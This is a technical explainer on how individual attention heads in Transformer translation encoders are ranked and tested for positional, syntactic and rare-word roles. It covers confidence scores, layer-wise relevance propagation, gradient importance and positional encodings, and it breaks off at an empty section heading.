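# Specialised attention heads in translation encoders: positional, syntactic and rare-word roles

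## Attention heads in a translation encoder, and what it means to give one a role

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text by repeatedly mixing information between the words of a sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its encoder turns each piece of the source sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and its decoder uses those vectors to produce the translation one piece at a time.

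The standard translation encoder does this mixing in 48 small units called attention heads. For each word, a head divides its attention among all the words in the sentence, including that word itself. The shares are numbers between 0 and 1 that anyone with the model can print out. Vaswani and colleagues did so and remarked that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". Two years later, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) reported in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that only a few encoder heads matter much for the translation, and that these few have recognisable roles: attending to a neighbouring word, to a grammatically related word, or to the rarest word in the sentence.

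### What the encoder does with a sentence

The encoder works on tokens, which are often smaller than words. Byte-pair encoding builds them by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs together, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (about 32,000 tokens per language for Voita and colleagues). Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. A claim that a head "points to the subject" is therefore about tokens, and when the subject is a long or unusual noun, whoever tests the claim has to decide which of its tokens counts.

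Each token starts as a learned vector of 512 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Without the second vector, the encoder could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because the attention computation itself does not depend on word order. Vaswani and colleagues built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They expected this to make it easy for a model to learn attention by relative position, because moving a fixed number of places along the sentence is then a linear operation on the position vector. Position vectors learned during training gave nearly identical translation scores.

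The token vectors then pass through six layers. In each layer, the attention heads mix information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, expanding it from 512 numbers to 2,048 and reducing it back to 512. Only attention lets one token's vector affect another's, so if the encoder relates a verb to its subject, at least one head must carry the information between them, directly or through other tokens.

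### One head, worked by hand

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys together fix the weights, and the values are what the head averages. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

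where d_k is the length of a key, 64 in the standard model. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every key and divides each result by √d_k. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's output for the token is the average of the values under those weights.

This example uses the sentence "She reads old books" and a toy head with keys of length 4, so √d_k is 2. The numbers are invented, and each word is a single token. The token to update is "reads", with query (2, 0, 2, 0).

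| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (2, 0) |
| reads | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 1) |
| old | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 1) |
| books | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (4, 2) |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output for "reads" is 0.10 × (2, 0) + 0.04 × (0, 1) + 0.10 × (1, 1) + 0.76 × (4, 2), or roughly (3.3, 1.7). About three quarters of the weight falls on "books", the object of the verb. This could be chance in a single sentence, but if a trained head did the same for verbs and their objects across thousands of sentences, it would be a candidate for a role.

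Without the division by √d_k, "books" would receive 0.96 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer keys produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradient, the signal that training relies on, almost vanishes.

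The input to a real encoder also includes an end-of-sentence token, which receives some of the attention. Voita and colleagues exclude this token when they look for a head's largest weight because they don't consider it a real token.

### From one head to 48

Each layer runs eight heads side by side. Every head has its own three matrices and produces 64 numbers per token. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end, which restores the length of 512, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, W^O. Cutting W^O into eight blocks of 64 rows shows what this does:

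$$\mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,\mathrm{head}_8)\,W^O=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathrm{head}_i\,W^O_i$$

A layer multiplies each head's output by that head's block of the output projection matrix and sums the results, so it makes sense to ask how the translation changes when one head's term is set to zero.

The model adds this sum to the token's vector from before the attention step, a shortcut called the residual connection, and then rescales the result. A head therefore adjusts a token's vector rather than replacing it. If every head in a layer produced zeros, the layer would still pass the sentence on to the next. The standard encoder has six layers of eight heads, or 48 heads in total.

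The decoder has attention heads too, and a full translation model uses attention in three places:

- In **encoder self-attention**, source tokens attend to source tokens, in both directions.
- In **decoder self-attention**, the tokens of the translation attend to themselves and to earlier ones. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.
- In **decoder-encoder attention**, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder's output. The decoder has no other access to the source sentence.

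The standard model has 144 heads, 48 in each of three places. Encoder self-attention heads run before the decoder produces the first word of the translation, so they can help only indirectly, by improving the vectors the decoder receives. Their usefulness is therefore harder to judge than that of decoder-encoder heads, whose weights at least connect a word of the translation with words of the source.

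Large language models now lead the field, and they mostly drop the encoder and treat source and translation as one running text. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that most of that year's 36 entrants used them and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Encoders are still in use, however. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built translators with and without an encoder from the same language model, LLaMA 3, and all their models of 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a 70-billion-parameter language model.

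### Dependency relations and BLEU

Judging whether a head follows grammar requires a description of the grammar. Dependency analysis describes a sentence as a set of labelled links, each running from a governing word to a word that depends on it. Linguists usually call the governing word the "head", but "governor" avoids confusion with attention heads. Adding one word to the example sentence gives "She often reads old books", which contains all four relations that Voita and colleagues tested.

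| Label | Relation | Governor | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| nsubj | nominal subject | reads | She |
| dobj | direct object | reads | books |
| amod | adjectival modifier | books | old |
| advmod | adverbial modifier | reads | often |

They picked these relations partly because they cover the main arguments of the verb and partly because some of them can determine word forms in the target language. For example, a Russian verb has to agree with its subject, and a Russian adjective takes its gender, number and case from its noun. A head can follow a link in either direction. Pointing from verbs to subjects is a different job from pointing from subjects to verbs, so the two have to be counted separately in a test.

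Most of the work on encoder heads measures translation quality with BLEU. For each length from one to four words, BLEU computes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in a human reference translation. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. The scale runs from 0 to 100. Vaswani and colleagues reached 28.4 from English into German, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. In their experiments, a model with eight heads per layer scored almost 1 point higher than a single-head model of the same size. Scores from different test sets or target languages are not comparable.

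A wrong pronoun lowers a BLEU score about as much as a harmless synonym, since both are words missing from the reference. A model can therefore lose a head that affects one word in every tenth sentence and keep nearly the same BLEU.

### The models behind the 2019 findings

Voita and colleagues trained standard six-layer, eight-head models to translate from English into Russian, German and French. To keep the comparison fair, they gave each model the same number of parameters and 2.5 million sentence pairs from the WMT collection, which the annual machine translation conference publishes. The English-Russian part had that many pairs after they excluded two large sources, the UN texts and a web crawl.

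A fourth model, also English to Russian, was trained on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles to check whether the findings depend on the type of text. WMT sentences average 24 tokens, and subtitles average 8. With all heads in place, the English-Russian models scored 29.6 BLEU on WMT and 32.4 on subtitles. The comparison of syntactic heads across target languages used the same 50,000 held-out English sentences for all three WMT models.

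All four models translated from English, which marks most grammatical relations by word order and usually puts a subject just before its verb. Heads that find subjects might have a harder task, or just a different one, in a language with free word order, but we can't tell from these models.

### What earlier studies averaged away

Researchers looked for linguistic structure in attention weights before 2019. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, describe two such studies of Transformer encoders from a 2018 workshop. Raganato and Tiedemann derived dependency relations from the weights and found a significant amount of syntactic information at every layer. Mareček and Rosa used the weights to build whole sentence trees, which often captured noun phrases and short verb phrases but missed larger units. Neither study identified what individual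 heads do. Voita and colleagues note that Raganato and Tiedemann scored their trees without regard to relation type, so a head that tracked only grammatical objects would not have stood out.

Other work, including an earlier study by Elena Voita, pooled the heads and looked at the average or maximum of their weights. Averaging can hide a specialised head. Suppose the worked head in the toy example, which puts 0.76 of its attention from "reads" on the object "books", shares its layer with seven heads that spread their attention evenly, 0.25 on each of the four words. The average weights for "reads" are then nearly even, with 0.23 on "She", 0.22 on "reads", 0.23 on "old" and 0.31 on "books".

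The maximum keeps the 0.76 but doesn't show which head produced it. It also treats every head alike, so a sharp head that the decoder hardly uses looks the same as one the translation depends on.

Pooling did less harm where the researchers had designed the model to be readable. Voita's written-up talk *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* describes her 2018 model, which could draw on the preceding sentence only through one added attention layer. The weights in that layer linked the pronoun "it" to the noun it stood for, such as "heart" in the sentence before. She and her co-authors knew where to look because they had built the model that way. In an ordinary encoder with 48 heads, nobody knows in advance where to look, so researchers have to rank and examine each head individually.

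### Three meanings of "this head does X"

Saying that a head "tracks objects" can mean that the head attends to objects, that the model needs it to, or that the model would translate better if it attended to them more strongly. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three claims and use a separate measurement for each in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*.

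For *attends*, they average the attention weight the head gives to the relation. For the other two, they intervene in the running model, forcing the total weight on the chosen words to a set value while keeping the proportions among the remaining words the same. The head's attention to a relation is *necessary* if performance drops when they force the weight down to 0.01, and *beneficial* if performance rises when they force it up to 0.99. In the toy head, the necessity test would cut the weight on "books" from 0.76 to 0.01 and divide the other 0.99 among "She", "reads" and "old".

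None of these claims implies another. A head can reliably attend to objects even though the model doesn't need it, because a second head delivers the same information. This could happen in translation encoders, since Voita and colleagues found several heads that appeared responsible for the same dependency relation. A head may also give a relation little weight, yet improve the translation when someone increases that weight.

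Most of the 2019 evidence for roles concerns where heads attend. The accompanying relevance scores and pruning experiments bear on whether a head is needed, but only as a whole, since removing a head that tracks objects also removes anything else it does. The 2019 experiments do not show whether stronger attention would help.

Maka and colleagues found that the average attention a head gives to a relation does not necessarily correlate with the model's performance, and they take this as a sign that models develop redundant heads during training. They studied four decoder-only language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, using words whose translation depends on context. The result would need to be tested on a 48-head encoder before being applied to one, but it is reason enough to ask which of the three claims the measurements support for any reported role.

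## Ranking heads by confidence and by contribution to the output

Nobody can study all 48 heads closely across thousands of sentences, so researchers must first choose which ones to examine. Voita and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer, looked at the attention weights of those near the top, and found the positional, syntactic and rare-word roles there. They then tested every head for these roles. They would have missed a role that exists only among low-ranked heads, so the choice of ranking affects which roles a researcher can discover.

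The heads were ranked by two measures, confidence and relevance. Confidence is computed from the attention weights alone, while relevance is computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the model's output back to the heads.

### Confidence

When a head updates a token, it gives a weight to each token in the sentence. The head's confidence is the largest of these weights, averaged over all the tokens it updates in a set of evaluation sentences. If the largest weights for four tokens are 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.3, the confidence is 2.85 / 4, or about 0.71. A head whose largest weight is 0.71 for every token has about the same confidence, but the first head focuses strongly on one token in three cases and spreads its attention more widely in the fourth. The individual values are therefore worth checking as well as the average.

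Excluding the end-of-sentence token can completely change a head's measured confidence. Attention weights have to sum to 1 even when no word matches the query well, and the end-of-sentence token is available in every sentence to take the excess. Suppose a head gives that token a weight of 0.9 and gives no real word more than 0.06. This looks like one of the sharpest heads in the model if the token is counted, even though it hardly connects any words, but its largest weight drops to 0.06 once the token is excluded. Anyone repeating the measurement also has to decide whether to rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, which would turn 0.06 into 0.6. The definition in the 2019 paper mentions no rescaling.

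Sentence length also affects confidence. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.125 in an eight-token sentence, the average length in the subtitle data, and about 0.04 in a 24-token sentence, the average in the WMT data. Confidence values are therefore not quite comparable between models trained on the two datasets.

Confidence takes little compute to measure because it requires only a run of the encoder. However, like the pooled maximum weights of earlier studies, it can't show whether the decoder uses a confident head's output.

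### How LRP divides up a score

Researchers first developed LRP to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues applied it to machine translation in 2017, and Voita and colleagues followed their rules.

Each time the decoder produces a token, it gives every token in the target vocabulary a score, called a logit. LRP starts from the highest logit and works backwards through the network, dividing that number among the neurons of each layer. (A neuron here is just one number in one of the model's vectors.) The method rests on a conservation principle, which requires the relevance scores R in every layer to add up to the same total, the logit f:

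$$f=\sum_{d}R_d^{(l+1)}=\sum_{d}R_d^{(l)}$$

If the winning token has a logit of 10, the neurons in each layer share out 10 among themselves.

To divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs, LRP needs a rule for each kind of calculation. Most neurons v are weighted sums of inputs u, and each input then receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. The weight ratio is

$$w_{u\to v}=\frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'}W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

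where W is the learned weight on each connection. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the neuron's value is 4 and the shares are 75% and 25%. A neuron with relevance 2 would pass 1.5 to the first input and 0.5 to the second.

The shares are harder to interpret when contributions have opposite signs. If two inputs contribute 3 and -1 to a neuron, its value is 2 and their shares are 150% and -50%. The shares still add up to 100%, so conservation holds, but neither is a portion of a whole. With contributions of 3 and -2.9, the shares are 3,000% and -2,900%. The first input's share would be 75% if the second contributed 1. It rises to 3,000% only because the second input nearly cancels the first, whose contribution is 3 in all three cases.

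When a neuron multiplies its inputs, the rule gives each input a share of the relevance equal to its value divided by the sum of the inputs. In 1 × 4, the first factor gets 20% and the second 80%. This convention is debatable, since setting either factor to zero would make the product zero.

A neuron usually feeds several others, so its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each:

$$r_{u\leftarrow v}=\sum_{z}w_{u\to z}\,r_{z\leftarrow v}$$

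Here v is the output being explained and z runs over the neurons that u feeds directly. If u supplies 75% of the input to a neuron with relevance 2 and 10% of the input to a neuron with relevance 5, then u receives a relevance of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

The calculation for a head stops at the encoder layer that contains it, without continuing to the input words. Relevance reaches a sixth-layer head after passing back through the decoder and the last step of the encoder. For a first-layer head, it must also pass through the five encoder layers above, so any flaw in the rules has more chances to distort the result.

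### From neurons to a ranking

To rank the heads, Voita and colleagues sum the relevance of each head's neurons for each generated token and normalise the sums over the heads in the layer. They then average the normalised values over all generation steps in a development set, a collection of sentences kept apart from the training data.

Take a toy layer with three heads of two neurons each.

| Head | Relevance of its neurons | Sum | Share of the layer |
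|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 3 | 8 | 80% |
| B | 4 and -3 | 1 | 10% |
| C | 1 and 0 | 1 | 10% |

Heads B and C tie, even though B has a strong effect in both directions and C has hardly any. Cancellation between heads can instead exaggerate a lead. If three heads have sums of 6, 1 and -5, the total is only 2, so the top head's share is 300%.

Normalisation also removes the information needed to compare layers. Part of a layer's relevance bypasses the heads through the residual connection, so the heads' combined share can vary between layers. Suppose the heads of layer 2 together receive 40% of the total relevance and those of layer 5 receive 4%. A head with half of its layer's share scores 50% in either layer, although it accounts for 20% of the output score in layer 2 and only 2% in layer 5. The normalised scores therefore can't be used to determine which of the six layers' top heads contributes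 most to the output.

Averaging over steps favours heads that are useful all the time. Suppose a head has a relevance of 80% when the decoder produces a pronoun whose gender depends on an earlier noun, and 5% otherwise. If such pronouns occur at one step in 50, the head's average relevance is 6.5%, about half of the 12.5% that each head would have if all eight were equally relevant. Averaging only over the steps where the decoder produces these pronouns would make such a head easier to find.

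LRP explains the score of the token the model ranks highest, whether or not that token is correct. A head responsible for a mistranslation can therefore have high relevance.

### A gradient score

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, measured importance differently. They multiplied the output of each head h by a mask ξ_h. The mask is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head. Their score measures how strongly the model's loss reacts to a small change in the mask:

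$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{T}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

The loss L(x) measures how badly the model predicts the reference translation of example x, Att_h(x) is the head's output, and the expectation E averages over examples. The second form follows from the first by the chain rule and is easier to compute, because ordinary training software already provides the derivative of the loss with respect to a head's output.

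If the derivative for a sentence is 0.5, lowering the mask from 1 to 0.9 reduces the loss by about 0.05, so the head was slightly harmful there. If it is -0.5, the head was helping. The score uses the absolute value, so it is 0.5 in both cases. Michel and colleagues found this crucial because large positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel out.

This cancellation is to be expected in a trained model, because scaling a head's output by ξ_h has the same effect as scaling that head's block of the output matrix W^O, which training has already adjusted to reduce the loss. If training has fully converged, the average derivative over the training data is close to zero for every head, important or not, and the heads differ only in the size of the effect on individual examples.

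The gradient score measures the slope of the loss at a mask of 1. This slope predicts the effect of removing the head only if the loss changes linearly as the mask goes from 1 to 0. Removing a head with a slope near zero could still raise the loss considerably.

| Measure | What it requires | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A run of the encoder | The head usually puts most of its attention on one token |
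| LRP relevance | A translation and a backward calculation for every generated token | The head accounts for much of the winning token's score, compared with the other heads in its layer |
| Gradient score | Reference translations and one forward and backward pass per batch | A small change in the head's strength would noticeably change the loss |

LRP requires a separate backward calculation for each token in the translation, so 24 for a 24-token translation, because the normalisation applies to each prediction separately. Michel and colleagues point out that their score takes no longer to compute than an ordinary training step. Both methods are faster than removing the 48 heads one at a time and retranslating the test set after each removal.

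The gradient score is also relative to the layer, since Michel and colleagues divide it by the square root of the sum of the layer's squared scores. The normalised scores therefore don't show how much each layer contributes. Michel and colleagues still used them to order heads for pruning across a whole model, and this worked better than ordering heads by the effect of removing each one alone.

### What the rankings showed in 2019

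In each layer, LRP gave a few heads far more relevance than the rest. Voita and colleagues published these rankings for three of their models, one trained on English-Russian subtitles and the other two on English-German and English-French WMT data. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a single target language or type of text.

They reported that relevance also agreed with confidence "to a reasonable extent". They gave no correlation coefficient, so the claim rests on a visual comparison of 48 heads in the subtitle model, the only model for which they charted both measures side by side.

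Some of this agreement may come from how a head's output is calculated. A sharp head passes on one token's value vector almost intact, while a diffuse head averages many vectors that can partly cancel. If two tokens have the values (2, 0) and (-2, 0), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the output (1.6, 0), but equal weights produce (0, 0). The sharper head then contributes more just because its output is larger. Since confidence and contribution are linked in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

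The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, the rare-word head, which had low confidence. A researcher who picked heads by confidence alone would probably have missed it. I would therefore use confidence as a quick first look, not as a substitute for measuring contribution.

### Where the 2019 version of LRP falls short

Voita and colleagues state that their version of LRP ignores non-linear activation functions, so relevance passes through them unchanged. This is reasonable for the feed-forward network, where the activation function, ReLU, acts on one neuron at a time and replaces negative numbers with zero. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use the same rule for such functions because when a calculation has one input and one output, all the relevance has to go to that input.

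The harder cases are the softmax, where every weight depends on all the scores, and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector after attention and after the feed-forward network. The 2019 appendix gives rules for sums and products but none specifically for these two. It also doesn't specify how to divide relevance between attention weights and values, both of which the model computes from the sentence.

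Achtibat and colleagues assume that Ding and colleagues, whose rules the 2019 ranking follows, passed relevance through the softmax unchanged. This can produce extremely large values. A softmax turns even a score of 0 into a positive weight, so the rule can assign relevance to a score of 0, and the next step back then divides by that 0. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this rule on a question about Mount Everest, relevance values ranged from about -10^15 to 10^15, compared with -4 to 4 under better rules. The 2019 rankings look orderly across several models, so they probably don't contain errors that large, but smaller distortions would be much harder to notice.

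Layer normalisation causes a different problem. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, studied a simple relative of LRP called Gradient × Input, which multiplies each neuron's value by the derivative of the output with respect to it. They proved that the relevance entering a normalisation step from above and the relevance leaving it below are related by

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

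where x is the input to the step, y is its output and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε at one millionth, only about a millionth of the total gets through. Ali and colleagues also found that conservation fails inside attention heads, and they warn that some heads may be over- or underrepresented as a result.

This warning also applies to the gradient score, because its second form is Gradient × Input computed on a head's output, with the loss in place of the logit and an absolute value added. The score correctly measures how the loss responds to a small change, but it does not measure the head's share of the output.

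### Two ways to repair it

Ali and colleagues repair both steps by holding the divisor constant in layer normalisation and the attention weights constant in each attention head. The head's output then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of values, so the first rule of LRP applies.

In the toy head from "She reads old books", the first number in the output for "reads" is 3.34, and "books" supplies 0.76 × 4 = 3.04 of it. This gives "books" 91% of the relevance, more than its attention weight of 76%, because its value is also the largest.

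To test the rules, Ali and colleagues replaced every word of a sentence with a placeholder and then restored the words in order of relevance. The sooner the model's confidence in the correct answer rises, the better the relevance scores. On a set of film reviews, the area under the resulting curve rose from 0.847 with Gradient × Input to 0.908 with both repairs. Most of the gain came from the layer normalisation repair, which reached 0.907 alone, while the attention repair alone reached 0.855.

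Holding the attention weights constant means that queries and keys receive no relevance, which is a drawback for ranking heads. For example, a first-layer head might mark each verb so that a third-layer head can find it. If the mark affects only where the third-layer head attends, and not the values it passes on, the first-layer head gets no credit for it.

AttnLRP does give credit for this. It splits the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two. The half that goes to the weight then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, under a rule derived from a linear approximation:

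$$R_i^{\text{score}}=x_i\left(R_i^{\text{weight}}-s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{weight}}\right)$$

where x_i is a score and s_i is the attention weight that the softmax produces from it. Under this rule, a score of 0 always receives zero relevance, which prevents the explosion described above. For layer normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues kept Ali and colleagues' idea of a constant divisor.

They compared the two methods by checking whether the input token ranked most relevant lay inside the correct answer to a question. For the language model Mixtral 8x7B, it did 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with the earlier rules. For Flan-T5-XL, which has an encoder and a decoder like a standard translation model, the figures were 94% and 91%. The choice of method may therefore matter less for translation encoders, although this test measured the relevance of input tokens, not heads.

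The newer method has a drawback, because its equal split depends on the order of multiplication, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed. In 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, for example, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero always reduces the output by the full 24.

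They also compared relevance with the effect of removing each input token from BERT, an encoder-only language model. On one set of film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 when relevance passed only through the values and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On another set, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The value-only rule helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP could be more useful in the earlier ones. Neither rule is an obvious choice for ranking heads in six layers.

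### Has anyone rechecked the 2019 ranking?

None of these three papers recomputes the 2019 ranking of translation heads. Ali and colleagues tested classifiers of text, images and molecules, Achtibat and colleagues tested language and vision models, and You and colleagues tested BERT and a small image classifier. Their results give reason to doubt the exact relevance values from 2019, but don't show that the top heads would change.

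Anyone who rechecks it should look at how the software treats the whole network, not only the attention heads. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of LRP for Transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and omitted the feed-forward blocks. Relevance passes through a feed-forward network in every layer before it reaches a first-layer encoder head.

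Newer tools may reduce the work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which starts from the output and moves backwards through the record of calculations that training software keeps for computing gradients. It normally processes each operation after all the relevance from later operations has arrived. Because it works on individual operations, it isn't tied to one model architecture.

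A sensible recheck would rank the heads twice, once with relevance passing only through the values and once with AttnLRP. Heads that rank first in their layer both times are the safest candidates for closer study. If the first-layer head ranked high only under AttnLRP, this would suggest it matters mainly by affecting where later heads attend.

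## Testing for positional heads

Positional heads, which attend to a neighbouring word, are the easiest of the three types to test for because the test needs only the attention weights. For every token in a sample of sentences, the tester finds the token that receives the head's largest weight and records its relative position (-1 for the previous token, 0 for the token itself, +1 for the next token). Voita and colleagues call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time.

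The table shows invented counts for three heads over 1,000 tokens.

| Head | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | Elsewhere | Top share | Positional at 90%? | Positional at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 940 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 840 | 60 | 84% | No | Yes |
| C | 20 | 480 | 10 | 470 | 20 | 48% | No | No |

Lowering the threshold to 80% changes how head B is classified. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so it helps to report the share itself and examine the exceptions. If the exceptions are random, head B is a noisy next-token head. If they are mostly words whose grammatical partner is further away, head B may be attending to grammatical partners and look positional only because related words are often neighbours. Head C attends to a neighbour 95% of the time but fails at both thresholds because it divides its attention between the previous and next tokens.

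Tokens at the edge of a sentence need a separate rule. The first token has no predecessor, so even a perfect previous-token head has to put its largest weight somewhere else. Its maximum score is therefore 87.5% of tokens in an eight-token sentence, which is below the 90% threshold, and 96% in a 24-token sentence. The 2019 definition doesn't mention edge tokens. The simplest solution is to skip any token that lacks the relevant neighbour.

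The criterion also does not depend on the size of the largest weight. A head that gives the previous token 0.24 and four other tokens 0.19 each would pass, although about three quarters of its weight is on other tokens. The positional heads that Voita and colleagues found were much sharper. Each attended mainly to the token at position -1 or +1, and its largest weight averaged above 0.8 in every language pair.

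These heads largely overlapped with the most confident heads, as expected given their sharp attention, and with those that LRP ranked as most relevant. Voita and colleagues did not quantify either overlap. They found positional heads for all three target languages, and *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021) reports more generally that the most important heads in a multilingual model are not specific to one language pair.

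### How a head can learn a fixed offset

A head can find the previous token using the sine and cosine waves that Vaswani and colleagues add to the token vectors. For each frequency ω, the token at position j receives the pair (sin ωj, cos ωj). The frequencies range from 1 radian per token, for a wave that repeats about every 6 tokens, to about 1/10,000 radian per token, for a wave that repeats about every 63,000.

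Moving a pair one position along the sentence is a rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin\omega(j+1)\\ \cos\omega(j+1)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega & \sin\omega\\ -\sin\omega & \cos\omega\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin\omega j\\ \cos\omega j\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix contains ω but not j, so a head's learned key matrix can apply the same rotation to every token. If the query keeps its original pair, the score between the token at i and the token at j is

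$$\sin\omega i\,\sin\omega(j+1)+\cos\omega i\,\cos\omega(j+1)=\cos\big(\omega(i-1-j)\big)$$

A cosine is largest when its angle is 0, which happens here at j = i - 1, the previous token. Rotating the key the other way would put the maximum at the next token.

One frequency isn't enough, because a cosine repeats. The next table gives the scores for two frequencies and their sum.

| Distance of j from i - 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
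|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | -0.42 | -0.99 | 0.96 |
| ω = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.07 | -0.99 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.12 | -0.92 | -0.03 |

With ω = 1 alone, a token six places from the target scores almost as high as the target itself. Adding ω = 0.5 removes this false peak and increases the target's lead over its immediate neighbours from 0.46 to 0.58. Each extra frequency adds exactly 1 to the target's score and at most 1 to any other, so no added frequency can reduce the lead.

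Training can sharpen the peak further by enlarging the queries and keys. For the fifth token of an eight-token sentence, the summed scores give the previous token a weight of 0.39. Multiplying all the scores by 5 raises that weight to 0.90.

Attending by position is harder for a real head because its queries and keys also contain information about the words, so the positional part of the score has to outweigh the rest for every combination of words. In higher layers, the head also needs the layers below to preserve position information, which the residual connections help with.

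### Relative and rotary position codes

With sinusoidal codes, a head has to work out relative positions from absolute ones. *Position-aware Self-attention with Relative Positional Encodings for Slot Filling* (2018) describes this as an additional burden on the model. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, avoid it by adding a learned vector to each key:

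$$e_{ij}=\frac{x_iW^Q\,(x_jW^K+a_{ij})^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here e_ij is the score before the softmax, x_i and x_j are the token vectors, and a_ij depends only on the relative position j - i. A head can now favour the previous token directly, without a rotation, by producing queries that match the vector for relative position -1. Relative position vectors improved BLEU by 0.3 to 1.3 over sinusoidal codes in translation from English into German and French.

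Beyond a chosen distance k, all tokens in the same direction share one position vector. On English-German development data, BLEU was 12.5 with k = 0, which gives the model no information about word order. It rose to 25.5 with k = 1 and 25.8 with k = 2, and larger values up to 256 made almost no difference. With k = 1, the vectors distinguish only earlier tokens, the token itself and later tokens, so they can't single out the previous token. The drop of only 0.3 BLEU from k = 2 to k = 1 suggests either that direction matters more than exact adjacency or that several layers together can recover more precise positions.

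Rotary codes, now common in large language models, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) derives the score at one frequency θ as

$$(R(m\theta)q_m)^{T}(R(n\theta)k_n)=q_m^{T}R((n-m)\theta)k_n$$

where R is a rotation matrix. The absolute positions cancel, leaving only the difference.

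Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, construct a previous-token head using rotary encodings. Every token gets the same key, and every query is that key rotated by one step, so the rotary code aligns the query at i with the key at i - 1. They also prove that a head without any position code can't act as a previous-token head. Without a position code, two copies of a word have the same key in the first layer and get the same attention weight, so neither can receive more than half of the attention.

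In Gemma 7B, a decoder-only language model, Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head and a current-token head in the first layer. Both relied on the highest frequencies in the model's rotary codes, where moving by one token changes the angle most. The researchers also found that heavy use of these frequencies was a consistent sign of a positional head. Checking for it could serve as a second test in a translation encoder with rotary codes, although their evidence comes only from language models.

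They also found a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The 90% criterion would miss this head, because the position it attends to depends on whether the previous token is an apostrophe.

### Replacing learned heads with fixed patterns

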